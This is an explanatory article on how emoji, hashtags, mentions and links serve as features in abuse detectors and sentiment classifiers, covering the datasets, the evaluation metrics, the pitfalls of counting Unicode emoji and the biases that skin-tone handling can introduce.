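# Emoji, hashtags, mentions and links as predictors of abusive posts, and the bias they can carry

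## What surface signals are and how abuse detectors use them

Automatic abuse detectors are programs for finding social media posts that insult, threaten or harass people. Platforms use them to decide which posts to remove, hide or pass to a human moderator, and researchers use them to estimate how much abuse there is. Most of the evidence is in a post's words, but many detectors of the 2010s also counted its emoji, hashtags, mentions of other users and links. These are surface signals, which a program can find and count without analysing what the post means.

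An emoji is a small picture typed as a character, and people mostly use it to add the tone that plain text lacks. A hashtag is a word or phrase after the # sign that files the post under a topic so that strangers can find it. A mention is an account name after the @ sign. It addresses or names another user and usually notifies them. A link points to something elsewhere, such as a news story or a video.

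Suppose someone tells @amina that her talk was wonderful, and adds two clapping-hands emoji, #openday and a link to the slides. Someone else tells @amina to get out of the country, and adds the same emoji and hashtag and a link to a video. Both posts have the same counts: two emoji, one hashtag, one mention and one link. Such counts can help a detector only if abusive and harmless posts differ, on average, in how many of these symbols they contain.

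### Abuse, hate speech and offensive language

Abusive content covers hate speech, harassment and insults aimed at people. Hate speech is abuse that targets people for belonging to a protected group, such as one defined by race, religion or sexual orientation. Offensive language contains words that many people find crude or insulting, but it need not attack anyone, as when someone quotes a rap lyric or swears at a broken phone.

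Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) noted in *Understanding Abuse* that some messages one research team had labelled hate speech were only derogatory or offensive by other teams' rules. They suggested instead sorting abuse by whether it targets a particular person or organisation or a whole group, and by whether it is explicit or can only be recognised from context. One of their examples of implicit abuse is a message telling a boy called Brendan that he looks gorgeous and asking which beauty salon he went to.

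Waseem and colleagues' scheme also gives a reason to look at mentions, because a program that detects abuse directed at someone has to identify the target, and they list mentions and proper names among the clues. This reasoning does not apply to a sneer at an entire ethnic group, which may tag no one. They also suggest, but have not tested, that annotators, the people who label posts, agree more readily when there is an identifiable victim. One cyberbullying study reported 93% agreement. Studies of harassment, offensive language and hate speech reported values of roughly 0.60 to 0.80 for kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers train and score detectors on these disputed labels.

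### Classifiers and their scores

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. To build one for abuse, researchers collect posts, have people attach a label such as "abusive" or "harmless" to each, and describe every post as a list of numbers. Each number is a feature. It might record how often a certain word occurs, or how many mentions the post contains. Training then gives every feature a weight. In logistic regression, a common and fairly transparent method, the estimated probability that a post is abusive is

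p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Here the x's are the features, the w's are their weights and b is a constant. If the weight on the mention count is positive, every extra mention raises the predicted probability of abuse, whether the author is recruiting people to harass someone or thanking five colleagues.

The table shows invented results for a detector run on 1,000 posts.

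| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Harmless | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all posts that are abusive, is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are abusive, here 30 of 68, or 0.44. Recall is the share of abusive posts that the detector catches, here 30 of 50, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.51. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged, here 38 of 950, or 4%. Accuracy is a poor guide when abuse is rare, because this detector classifies 94.2% of posts correctly while a program that never flagged anything would classify 95% correctly.

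Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of posts that are abusive. Suppose the same detector, with the same recall and false positive rate, runs on a platform where 1% of posts are abusive. Out of 10,000 posts, it now catches 60 of the 100 abusive ones and flags 396 harmless ones, so precision falls from 0.44 to 0.13. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate.

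### A detector built with counts

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) wanted to separate hate speech from language that is only offensive. They started with a lexicon from the website Hatebase of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They searched Twitter for tweets containing these terms, downloaded the timelines of the 33,458 users they found (85.4 million tweets) and randomly sampled about 25,000 tweets that contained a lexicon term. Workers on CrowdFlower, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. At least three workers judged each tweet and the majority label was used, which left 24,802 labelled tweets.

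Workers labelled about 5% of the tweets as hate speech and 76% as offensive, but they were unanimous about hate speech for only 1.3%. These proportions don't estimate how people talk on Twitter, because the tweets were selected using a slur lexicon. Even the harmless tweets contained a listed word, sometimes an innocent one such as "bird" or "charlie".

Most of the features came from the language of the tweet. Davidson and colleagues used sequences of one to three words, weighted so that terms common in one tweet and rare elsewhere counted for more, and sequences of parts of speech. They added a sentiment score, two readability scores and the length in characters, words and syllables. They also included surface signals, which they describe as "binary and count indicators for hashtags, mentions, retweets, and URLs". For hashtags, a binary indicator shows whether a tweet has any, and a count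 indicator shows how many it has. The list does not include an emoji count. After trying several kinds of model, they chose logistic regression, with one classifier for each of the three labels, and gave each tweet the label with the highest probability.

Overall, the model reached a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.90, but for hate speech alone, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61. Much of that gap comes from how rare hate speech was in the data. The model wrongly marked about 5% of some 18,800 offensive tweets as hate speech, which came to over 900 errors, compared with about 750 hate speech tweets it correctly identified. Performance on new tweets may be lower. Davidson and colleagues write that they trained the final model on the entire dataset and then used it to label each tweet, and a model tends to do better on posts it was trained on.

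Davidson and colleagues do not report how much the hashtag, mention and link counts contributed to this. Finding out would take an ablation, in which researchers remove a feature, retrain the model and see how far performance falls. Their error analysis deals almost entirely with words, but one of its cases shows that a count leaves out a hashtag's meaning. In that tweet, the user asked why nobody was boycotting the "redskins", then the name of an American football team, and included the tags #Redskins and #ChangeTheName. The tweet had the hate speech label, although it argues against racism. #ChangeTheName makes that position clear, but the count records only that the tweet has two hashtags.

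Founta, Chatzakou and colleagues (2018) give a partial answer in *A Unified Deep Learning Architecture for Abuse Detection*, using a released version of the same data with 24,783 tweets. They built a neural network with one path for the text and another for metadata, meaning information about a post other than the text itself. They scored it by AUC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The metadata path alone reached 0.75, the text path 0.91 and the two together 0.92. The metadata included counts of hashtags, mentions, emoticons and links, but also scores for sentiment, emotion and offensiveness, which derive from the words, so we can't attribute the 0.75 to the counts alone.

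The data remain in use, but Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues now warn users about them. In *hate speech and offensive language*, the repository for their code and tweets, they direct users to their later paper on racial bias in the dataset.

### The Founta dataset

Many later studies use a larger collection, described by Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*. They put abusive tweets at between 0.1% and 3% of the total, depending on the label. A purely random sample would therefore contain very few, and a keyword search would skew the data, so they combined a random sample with a filtered one. They drew 80,000 tweets from the 32 million that Twitter's public stream supplied over eleven days in March and April 2017. About 70,000 were chosen at random, and the other 10,000 were tweets that a sentiment program had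 scored as strongly negative and that contained at least one offensive word.

Before anyone labelled the tweets, Founta and colleagues counted the links, hashtags, mentions and emoji in each one to help with filtering and sampling. They removed suspected spam, retweets and tweets with little text, but they do not list their spam criteria. If those criteria used link or hashtag counts, as spam filters often do, the filtering changed how these signals are distributed in the data.

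The annotators began with seven labels and could not keep them apart. "Cyberbullying" was hardly ever chosen, so Founta and colleagues dropped it, and they merged "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive" because people confused them so often. Four labels remained:

- **Hateful:** language that expresses hatred towards a person or group, or demeans them, because of attributes such as race, religion or gender.
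- **Abusive:** strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language using profanity, which may debase someone or something or may just show intense emotion.
- **Spam:** advertising, phishing, malicious links and other unwanted material, usually repeated.
- **Normal:** everything else.

The "abusive" label is thus looser than the umbrella term, since its wording could cover a fan who swears with joy at a late goal. Five people judged each tweet. Of their judgments, 59% were normal, 22.5% spam, 11% abusive and 7.5% hateful. Nearly half of the annotators were Venezuelan and about a tenth came from the United States, which could matter when a tweet's meaning depends on American slang.

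The 10,000 tweets that software picked for their negative tone and offensive words raise the hateful and abusive shares considerably. Founta and colleagues compared equal numbers of random and picked tweets and put abusive and hateful tweets in the random part at about 4%. That seems to be a percentage of both parts combined, which would make the rate among random tweets closer to 8%. The higher figure also fits the full dataset's totals better, but either rate is far below the rate among the picked tweets. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2020), in *Public Dataset for "Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior"*, describe the larger version that circulates today, which has about 100,000 tweets. About 8,000 of these repeat another tweet's text because of retweeting, so a researcher who splits the file at random can end up testing a model on texts from its training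 set.

### What has replaced these detectors

Most current work uses transformers instead of the older detectors that combine word weights with hand-made counts. Transformers are neural networks that process a text as a sequence of small units, or tokens, and interpret each using the others as context. Large language models are transformers trained on huge amounts of text. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025, of which 55.4% used transformers or large language models. For example, in *PersonaHate* (2026), the researchers adapt general-purpose transformers to detect hate speech and also train large language models to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a text is hate speech.

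How much newer models improve on word weighting depends on the data. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) compares a word-weighting model with several newer ones. On posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, where the hatred is mostly explicit, accuracy rose from 89.7% with word weights to 93.2% with the best language model. On a harder collection, the same two models scored 65.5% and 75.7%.

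Platforms have moved the same way. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says its newer systems recognise slang, code words and "emoji meanings" that vary by region. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that employees called the changeover a "mess" and complained that the systems miss nuance. Meta replied that the systems' error rate is 13% below that of human reviewers. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, warn that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. Meanwhile, older tools are closing. Jigsaw says its *Perspective API*, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, will run until December 31, 2026, and cites falling demand for a standalone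 tool.

Emoji, hashtags, account names and links reach a transformer as tokens like any others, unless someone strips them first. If a certain emoji appeared mostly in abusive posts in the training data, the model can learn to associate it with abuse even if no one computed emoji counts. That association is harder to spot in a transformer than in a logistic regression, where a researcher can look up the weight.

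Explicit counts are still used where speed and cost matter more than subtlety. Some research detectors rely on metadata. The variables in *Hate is in the air! But where?* include the number of mentions and hashtags in a tweet and whether it has a link or an emoji. Everyday moderation tools act on a signal without using a model. Google's *Manage your channel's moderation settings* describes a setting that lets YouTube creators hold every comment containing a hashtag or a link, and according to Google's *Learn about comment settings*, such comments can be held for review for up to 60 days. Discord lets the people who run a server cap the number of mentions in a message and block anything above the cap. These rules are aimed at spam and mass pinging, but a mention cap can't distinguish a message welcoming ten new members from a raid. Draupnir, a moderation bot for chat rooms, has a similar rule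 with an example limit of three mentions. In *Mention Limit Protection*, its developers advise using the rule only as a last resort, when a community is under persistent attack.

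## How emoji, hashtags, mentions and links are counted

A rule that blocks messages with too many mentions needs a program to decide what a mention is. So does every classifier that uses a mention count, and the same goes for emoji, hashtags and links. Two research teams can make these decisions sensibly and still get different numbers from one post. Take this invented example:

> @northclinic @dr_osei three hours and nobody has called my name 👩🏾‍⚕️🙄 #StillWaiting https://example.org/queue

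A reader finds two mentions, two emoji (a woman health worker with medium-dark skin and a face rolling its eyes), one hashtag and one link.

### From post to feature vector

The simplest approach is to search for patterns. A program can look for an @ followed by letters, digits or underscores, which finds both mentions here. But the same pattern also matches "@northclinic" in the email address bookings@northclinic.org. A similar pattern for hashtags matches the "#1" in "we're #1", which Twitter never treated as a hashtag, and sometimes a # in the middle of a web address.

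X, formerly Twitter, parses posts itself and supplies the results with the posts researchers download. X's *Tweet object* describes lists of "entities" for hashtags, links, mentions and cashtags, which are stock symbols such as $TSLA. Each entry has a start and an end position, so a program can cut the item out of the text. The number of entries in a list is the count. Emoji are not among these entities, so researchers have to find them separately.

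The program then has to turn what it found into numbers. Four common options give these values for the example:

| | Presence | Raw count | Count per word | Log count, ln(1 + n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| Hashtags | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.69 |
| Mentions | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| Links | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.69 |

With raw counts, the post becomes the vector (2, 1, 2, 1), which a classifier receives alongside the features for its words.

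A presence feature records only whether a post contains a mention, so mentions after the first add nothing. With a raw count in a logistic regression, the tenth mention matters as much as the first. If the weight on mentions is 0.2, each one multiplies the odds of abuse by e^0.2, or 1.22, and ten of them multiply the odds by 7.4. A log count is a compromise in which going from no mentions to one adds 0.69 to the feature and going from nine to ten adds only 0.10. The choice between raw and log counts matters less for decision trees, which split posts at a threshold and can make the same splits with either.

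Counting per word assumes that two mentions in a short post are more informative than two in a long one. The result also depends on what counts as a word. The table divides by the eight ordinary words, but a program that counts every item in the post, including the emoji and the link, would divide by 14 and get 0.14 for mentions. Very short posts produce extreme values ("thanks" plus two mentions scores 2), and a post consisting only of emoji has no words to divide by.

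### Why one emoji can count as three

Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number, known as its code point. The eye-roll emoji is a single code point, U+1F644, but many other emoji are sequences of several code points that a phone draws as one picture. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Emoji* (2025) sets out the rules for building them, and the health worker in the example uses most of the machinery:

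| Code point | What it is | Listed as an emoji character? |
|---|---|---|
| U+1F469 | Woman | Yes |
| U+1F3FE | Medium-dark skin tone | Yes |
| U+200D | Zero-width joiner | No |
| U+2695 | Medical symbol | Yes |
| U+FE0F | Variation selector | No |

The second code point is a skin-tone modifier. There are five of these, based on a scale that dermatologists use, and each one changes the colour of the person or body part immediately before it. The standard recommends a generic, unrealistic colour, such as the yellow of smiley faces, when there is no modifier. The zero-width joiner is an invisible character that signals that the characters on either side of it should be drawn as a single picture. A device that lacks the picture shows the woman and the medical symbol separately. The variation selector, also invisible, specifies a colourful emoji where the character could otherwise appear as a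 plain black symbol.

The last column comes from the Unicode Consortium's *Emoji Data for UTS #51* (2025), a file that programmers use to look up which characters are emoji. A program that checks each code point in the post against this file counts four emoji (the woman, the skin tone, the medical symbol and the eye-roll), although the post contains only two.

If the author had left the health worker yellow, the same counter would have found three, because the skin tone adds one to the count. A thumbs-up likewise scores one in yellow and two in any of the five skin tones. A classifier with a positive weight on the emoji count would therefore give a post with a skin-toned emoji a higher probability of abuse than the same post with a yellow one, and a negative weight would make the probability lower. Some groups use skin tones more than others, so the error would affect them more. A presence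 feature avoids the error because both versions score 1, while a log count only reduces it.

The gap can be bigger for emoji that show two people. The emoji of two women holding hands is one code point in default yellow and two when both women are given the same skin tone. If one woman has medium skin and the other dark skin, the recommended sequence contains two women, two skin tones and a handshake, linked by joiners, so the counter records it as five emoji.

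Flags cause a different inconsistency. Most country flags consist of two special letters, such as C and A for Canada, and the data file lists each letter as an emoji character, so the Canadian flag counts as two. England's flag is a black flag followed by invisible tag characters that spell out "gbeng". The file lists only the black flag, so England's flag counts as one.

The file also lists the digits 0 to 9 and the # sign, because they form part of the "keycap" emoji that look like telephone buttons. A programmer who uses the list without excluding them will count five emoji in the example, because the # in #StillWaiting is included. Links can add more false matches. X replaces web addresses with short ones on its t.co domain, and a sample link in X's *Entities object* ends in "D0n7a53c2l", whose five digits would be counted as five emoji.

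To avoid these errors, a program should first divide the text into grapheme clusters, the units readers see as single characters, and then count the clusters that are emoji. The Unicode Consortium guarantees that no cluster boundary falls inside an emoji sequence, so the health worker emoji with a skin tone is not split. Existing libraries can do much of this, but users still have to choose a pattern. RubyDoc.info's *unicode emoji* documents a library with several patterns, from one that accepts only recommended sequences to one that matches single digits. The strictest pattern rejects a handball player emoji that lacks its final variation selector, but a looser one accepts it.

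Cleaning the text too early can make even a correct counter give the wrong total. Some scripts routinely delete invisible characters, including the joiner in the health worker emoji. Without the joiner, the emoji splits into a woman and a medical symbol, so the post then contains three emoji.

Emoji lists also go out of date. The Unicode Consortium released version 18.0 in September 2026 with nine new emoji characters, including a lighthouse that should reach keyboards in 2027. A counter that relies on the 2025 data file will miss the lighthouse because it is not in that file. Counts for old posts can also change when the list is updated. The chess pawn was not an emoji in version 5.0 of the standard but became one in version 11.0, so a newer counter can find emoji in an old post that an older counter did not.

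### Signals the author did not type

Even an accurate count can include items that the platform added. If the example is a reply to a post in which @northclinic mentioned @dr_osei, Twitter's reply button put both names at the start automatically, and the author may have typed neither. The mention count then partly measures how many people were already in the conversation. To count only deliberate mentions, a researcher has to separate the names at the start of a reply from those in its body.

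The platform's record of who a post replies to is useful, but it does not replace the list of mentions. X's *Tweet object* describes a field for the author of the original post, who is not always the user mentioned in the text. In one of X's sample posts, this field shows that the post is a reply, but the text mentions no one, which can happen when people continue their own threads.

Reposts can also add a mention that the person sharing them didn't write. The text of a retweet traditionally starts with "RT @" and the original author's name, so a simple pattern match counts this as a mention by the person sharing it. The text may also be cut short, which can remove a hashtag or link near the end. According to X's *data dictionary*, developers should get the complete message and its entities from the original post's own record. Quote posts come with at least two records, one for the new message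 and one for the post it quotes, and each can have its own hashtags and links. If someone quotes a racist post to condemn it, adding up both records attributes the racist post's hashtags to the critic.

The two main datasets differ in how reposts were handled. Davidson and colleagues used a separate feature for retweets, while Founta and colleagues filtered them out before labelling. Mention counts from the two datasets therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

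Links also need to be expanded. In one of X's examples, a t.co address leads to a bit.ly address, which leads to a YouTube video. The program counts one link whichever address it uses, but a researcher who wants to know how often abusive posts link to YouTube has to follow the redirects to the final address, and old short links may no longer work.

Attached photos can be counted as links, which is easier to miss. When someone adds a photo, a t.co address appears at the end of the text and, in the current data format, in the list of links. The sample reply from X with no mention has exactly one link, and it leads to a photo in a post by another account. Its entry has a display address starting with "pic.x.com" and an identifier for the attached media, so a program can exclude it from the count. The older format put media in a separate list, so the same post could have one link or none depending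 on when a researcher downloaded it.

A hashtag can contain several words. A classifier that has never seen #StillWaiting in training can't connect it with "still" or "waiting" unless a program splits the tag. The capital letters make this tag easy to split. For #refugeesnotwelcome, the program has to try possible divisions and choose the most plausible, and it must keep the word "not".

### Delete, keep or replace

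Counting is one use of these signals. Researchers also have to decide what to do with them in the text that a classifier learns from. The main treatments would change the example as follows:

| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | The post as typed |
| Delete all four signals | three hours and nobody has called my name |
| Replace mentions and links with placeholder tokens | [USER] [USER] three hours and nobody has called my name 👩🏾‍⚕️🙄 #StillWaiting [URL] |
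| Split hashtags | "#StillWaiting" becomes "still waiting" |
| Turn emoji into words | "🙄" becomes "face with rolling eyes" |

Deleting all emoji, hashtags, mentions and links removes the eye-roll emoji that gave the post its tone, leaving a neutral complaint. Replacing mentions and links with placeholders preserves their number and position but hides whom the author addressed, so a classifier can't learn that posts naming a particular account tend to be abusive. Some researchers use similar masking to reduce bias.

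Several of these treatments appear in systems built for SemEval, a regular contest where research teams work on the same language task with the same data. In Task 5 of the 2019 contest, teams had to detect hate speech against women or immigrants in English and Spanish tweets.

Zhang, Wojatzki and colleagues (2019), in *ltl.uni-due at SemEval-2019 Task 5*, deliberately kept mentions, hashtags, links and emoji because they thought these "may provide useful signals for classification". Their example was Donald Trump's account name, which might indicate hatred towards immigrants. A mention count would not capture this, because it doesn't record which account is mentioned. They did not test their hypothesis. They measured performance after removing other groups of features, such as sentiment scores and lists of hateful words, but never removed the four signals. Their best setup used only the 1,000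 most common words and 200 most common character sequences, so any handle, hashtag or emoji outside those lists was dropped even though the preprocessing had kept it.

Chiril, Benamara and colleagues (2019), in *The binary trio at SemEval-2019 Task 5*, deleted mentions and links, along with the "RT" marker, common function words and anything shorter than three characters. They kept hashtags because they had noticed tweets that seemed positive until the hashtag turned them negative. When they tried removing hashtags, accuracy fell by 4% and the F-score by 5%. This suggests that the words inside hashtags are worth keeping, but a count of hashtags might have recovered little of the loss.

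A program can delete a signal from the text and still use it, as long as it records the signal first. The system that Chiril and colleagues submitted used the number of positive emoji, the number of negative emoji and whether the tweet had a link, along with the remaining words.

A third team, Perelló, Tomás and colleagues (2019), removed links and punctuation but kept emoji in *UA at SemEval-2019 Task 5*. They had tried several preprocessing variants but do not report how the others scored. They then discarded any feature absent from more than 99.9% of tweets. With 9,100 English training tweets, this meant an emoji had to appear in at least ten to be kept. Splitting emoji by skin tone makes this threshold harder to reach. If 30 tweets contain the same hand gesture, spread evenly over yellow and five skin tones, each version appears in only five tweets, and a program that treats them as separate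 tokens drops all six.

The contest results can't show which treatment is best, because the systems also differed in their classifiers, word features and training data. On the English test data, the macro-F1 score, which averages the F1 for hateful and harmless tweets, was 0.475 for Zhang and colleagues, who kept everything, 0.48 for Perelló and colleagues, who removed links, and 0.35 for Chiril and colleagues. All three systems did far worse on the test tweets than on the development tweets. Finding the best treatment would require training one system several times and changing only how it treats a single signal.

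Turning emoji into words lets a model use what it has learned about the phrase "rolling eyes" even if the emoji was rare in its training data, but it also adds words the author never wrote. The health worker emoji becomes "woman health worker: medium-dark skin tone", while the yellow version becomes just "woman health worker". A hate speech detector may have learned to associate words like "woman", "dark" and "skin" with posts about gender and race.

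Researchers who convert emoji to text would do better to use the short everyday names than the permanent Unicode ones. The Unicode Consortium explains that "black" and "white" in symbol names usually distinguish filled shapes from outlines and do not refer to skin. For example, the formal name of the raised index finger is WHITE UP POINTING INDEX, whatever skin tone follows it. Researchers would also do well to decide explicitly whether to drop the skin tone.

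### What current tokenizers do

A transformer can process a post without any of these treatments because its tokenizer divides almost any text into tokens. Tokenizers differ in how they handle emoji. The original BERT, an influential transformer from 2018, has a fixed vocabulary and replaces characters outside it with a single "unknown" token. Many emoji therefore become the same token, so keeping them in the text may help very little.

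Most current large language models use tokenizers that can fall back on bytes, the small units in which computers store text. These tokenizers can represent any emoji, but rare ones take several tokens. The eye-roll emoji is four bytes long, the yellow health worker 13 and the toned one 17. Those are the maximum token counts, and the actual counts are usually lower because tokenizers merge common byte sequences. The model doesn't add up these tokens as a crude counter would, and with enough examples it can learn what the whole sequence means. Still, the toned version tends to be longer and rarer, so the model has less to learn from.

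Some social media models build in the older treatments. BERTweet, a transformer trained on 850 million English tweets, replaces mentions and links with placeholder tokens and converts emoji into words before tokenizing the text. Anyone who uses it has to prepare new posts the same way, or the input won't match the training data.

### When platforms change the rules

Counts also shift when a platform changes what people can post. In spring 2017, around the time Founta and colleagues were collecting their tweets, Twitter stopped counting the names at the start of a reply towards its 140-character limit. People could then start a reply with eight mentions and still have all 140 characters for the message.

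Instagram allowed 30 hashtags per post for years, then cut the limit to five in late 2025. In a collection that spans the change, a post with 20 hashtags must predate it, so a classifier could use hashtag counts to infer when posts were written while appearing to detect abuse. Threads, Meta's text-based platform, allows one topic tag per post and displays it without the # sign. A search for # can therefore miss the tag, and a count from the platform's own data can only be zero or one, so it records only whether a tag is present.

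Link counts on X have changed because people post links differently. In 2024, X's owner, Elon Musk, advised users to put links in a reply instead of the main post, since posts with links tended to reach fewer people. When someone follows this advice, the main post has no links and the reply has one, though together they serve the same purpose as a single post did before.

On Bluesky, a smaller network with a similar format, a reply contains a pointer to the post it answers, and the app does not insert the other person's name into the text. A mention there is more likely to be deliberate than one at the start of an X reply, so a weight learned on X may not suit it. Bluesky posts can also have hashtags that are not in the text, and a link preview can remain after the author deletes the address. Bluesky measures the positions of entities in bytes, so a program that counts characters will extract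 the wrong text for any entity that follows an emoji.

Access to the data affects which of these errors researchers can fix. Bluesky makes its stream of public posts freely available, but X ended free access for most research in 2023. Many older Twitter datasets circulate only as lists of post IDs. Anyone who wants the full entity lists has to pay to download the posts again, and any that users have since deleted will be missing. Researchers who have only a saved copy of the text can recount its emoji accurately, but if an earlier team replaced every link with [URL], they can't tell which links were photos.

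## What sentiment research found about emoji and hashtags

Researchers used emoji and hashtags to study sentiment before they used them to look for abuse. Sentiment analysis sorts texts by the feeling they express, usually into positive, negative and neutral. Companies wanted it to track what Twitter users thought of their products. Much of the early work used emoticons, faces typed with punctuation such as :) and :(, because emoji keyboards were not yet common.

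Sentiment researchers used emoticons and hashtags mostly because they were a practical source of labels. A classifier needs thousands of labelled examples, and paying people to read tweets is slow and expensive. Someone who ends a tweet with :) or #bestfeeling has already roughly labelled it, and a program can collect millions of these tweets for free.

### Smileys as free labels

Training on a signal that is already in the data, instead of on human judgments, is called distant supervision. Some of the labels are wrong, so researchers rely on having a great many of them. Jonathon Read tried it with emoticons on Usenet, an early discussion network, in 2005. The best-known Twitter version comes from Go, Bhayani and Huang (2009), in *Twitter Sentiment Classification Using Distant Supervision*. Their procedure had five steps:

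1. They searched Twitter for :) and :( every two minutes, taking 100 tweets at a time. The search also returned tweets with equivalent emoticons.
2. They labelled tweets with a happy face positive and tweets with a sad face negative. They threw out retweets, duplicates and tweets that had both.
3. They replaced usernames and links with placeholder tokens and cut repeated letters to two, so "loooove" became "loove".
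4. They deleted the emoticons.
5. They trained classifiers on the remaining text of 800,000 positive and 800,000 negative tweets.

Step 4 is necessary because a classifier trained with the emoticons left in could match almost every training label from the emoticon alone. It would learn little about words, which are the only evidence it has in a tweet without an emoticon.

The best of these classifiers was a maximum entropy model (another name for logistic regression) that used single words and word pairs. It correctly classified about 83.0% of a small set of hand-labelled tweets. Those tweets were all either positive or negative, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Adding neutral tweets makes the task much harder.

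A classifier trained on tweets with the emoticons deleted can't use emoticons in new tweets, although they are among the more useful clues to how the author feels. Words that express sentiment can also serve as automatic labels, as they do in Bora's *Summarizing Public Opinions in Tweets*.

A more basic problem is that emoticons are poor labels for the text alone. In a study with live users, Boia, Faltings and colleagues found that an emoticon's sentiment agreed substantially with the sentiment of the whole tweet, but agreed with the accompanying text only slightly more often than chance. In "my train is cancelled :)", the emoticon may well show the author's mood correctly, but a classifier trained on the text alone learns to treat "cancelled" as a happy word. Go and colleagues probably overcame this problem by using a large number of tweets. If a word appears even slightly more often with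 sad faces than with happy ones, the difference becomes reliable after several thousand tweets.

### The same signals as features

A smiley can also stay in the post and serve as a feature. The results for features are more mixed.

Kouloumpis, Wilson and Moore had the most success in *Twitter Sentiment Analysis* (2011). They picked hashtags that seemed to show a tweet's mood, such as #bestfeeling and #epicfail, plus some neutral ones such as #job, and used them to label 222,570 training tweets. Their baseline classifier used the 1,000 most informative words and word pairs. They then added features from a list of sentiment words, and "microblogging" features that recorded whether a tweet had positive, negative or neutral emoticons or abbreviations, words in capitals, or stretched words.

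Kouloumpis and colleagues got their best result with both additions, an average F-measure of 0.68 on about 4,000 hand-labelled tweets. They concluded that the microblogging features were clearly the most useful. Only 200 of the test tweets were negative, so the evidence about negative tweets is limited. The microblogging features also did not include counts of hashtags, mentions or links.

*Sentiment Analysis of Twitter Data* (Agarwal, Xie and colleagues, 2011) found that counting hashtags, mentions and links didn't help to classify tweets as positive or negative. A classifier that used only single words got 71.35% of tweets right. Adding a group of features that ignore sentiment, including these counts, lowered accuracy to 70.1%, a drop smaller than the normal variation between test rounds. Adding features based on positive and negative words, emoticons and hashtags then raised it to 75.39%,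 and nearly all of that gain came from combining a word's sentiment with its part of speech.

Preprocessing explains some of this. Agarwal and colleagues had replaced every link and mention with a placeholder token and every emoticon with a token for its sentiment, and the word-based classifier treated these tokens as words. The tokens for links, positive emoticons and negative emoticons were consistently among its 15 most informative "words". The classifier's input already included whether a tweet had a link, so a separate count could add only the number of links.

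The most informative test comes from *NRC-Canada* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and Zhu, 2013), which describes the system that won the 2013 SemEval contest on tweet sentiment. The system used the signals in both ways. Its features included the number of hashtags and the presence of positive and negative emoticons. It also used two large lexicons, or lists of words with sentiment scores, which the team built by distant supervision, one from 775,000 tweets with hashtags such as #good and #terrible, and the other from the 1.6 million tweets that Go and colleagues had collected.

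To score a word w, Mohammad and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) ]

score(w) = PMI(w, positive) − PMI(w, negative)

The subtraction cancels p(w), so the score depends only on how common the word is in each group. If "delayed" appears in 10 of every 10,000 positive tweets and 40 of every 10,000 negative ones, its score is log₂(10/40), or −2.

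The team then ran an ablation, removing one group of features at a time. The scores below are the average of the F1 for positive and negative messages, multiplied by 100. The second test used phone text messages, but the training data contained only tweets.

| Features removed | Tweets | Text messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.02 | 68.46 |
| All lexicons, including three compiled by hand | 60.42 | 59.73 |
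| Word and character sequences | 61.77 | 67.27 |
| Lexicon built from hashtag labels | 65.22 | 70.28 |
| Lexicon built from emoticon labels | 65.25 | 67.33 |
| Hashtag count, emoticons, capitals, punctuation and stretched words | 69.16 | 68.28 |

Removing either of the automatic lexicons lowered the score on tweets by almost four points, and removing both lowered it by 5.24. Removing the hashtag count and the emoticon features, along with three other groups of features, changed almost nothing. Hashtags and emoticons were therefore valuable as labels but added little as extra features. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that the word and character sequences already captured the same information, since a character sequence can be a smiley or part of a hashtag. A system with fewer other features could still gain from them. In *Exploiting Emoticons in Sentiment Analysis*, Bal, de Jong and colleagues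 improved a classifier that relied only on a word lexicon by adding a lexicon of emoticons.

Removing the hashtag lexicon improved the system's score on text messages by 1.82 points. A word's sentiment in tweets with hashtags like #good or #terrible was apparently a poor guide to its sentiment in text messages, so a lexicon built from one kind of writing may not transfer to another.

### A sentiment score for each emoji

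By 2015, emoji were common enough for researchers to score them one at a time. Kralj Novak, Smailović and colleagues (2015), in *Sentiment of Emojis*, had 83 people label over 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages as negative, neutral or positive. About 4% of the tweets contained emoji. For each emoji, the researchers worked out what share of its occurrences fell in tweets with each label, and the score is the positive share minus the negative share:

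s = p₊ − p₋

The face with tears of joy, the most frequent emoji in the data, occurred 14,622 times, with 47% of occurrences in positive tweets, 29% in neutral ones and 25% in negative ones. Its sentiment score, on a scale from −1 to +1, is the positive share minus the negative share, or 0.47 − 0.25 = 0.22.

A rare emoji could get an extreme score by chance, so Kralj Novak and colleagues calculated each share as (n + 1) / (N + 3), where N is the emoji's total occurrences and n is the number in tweets with that label. An emoji seen five times, always in positive tweets, gets a positive share of 6/8 and a negative share of 1/8, so its score is 0.625 instead of 1. For the face with tears of joy, the correction makes no visible difference.

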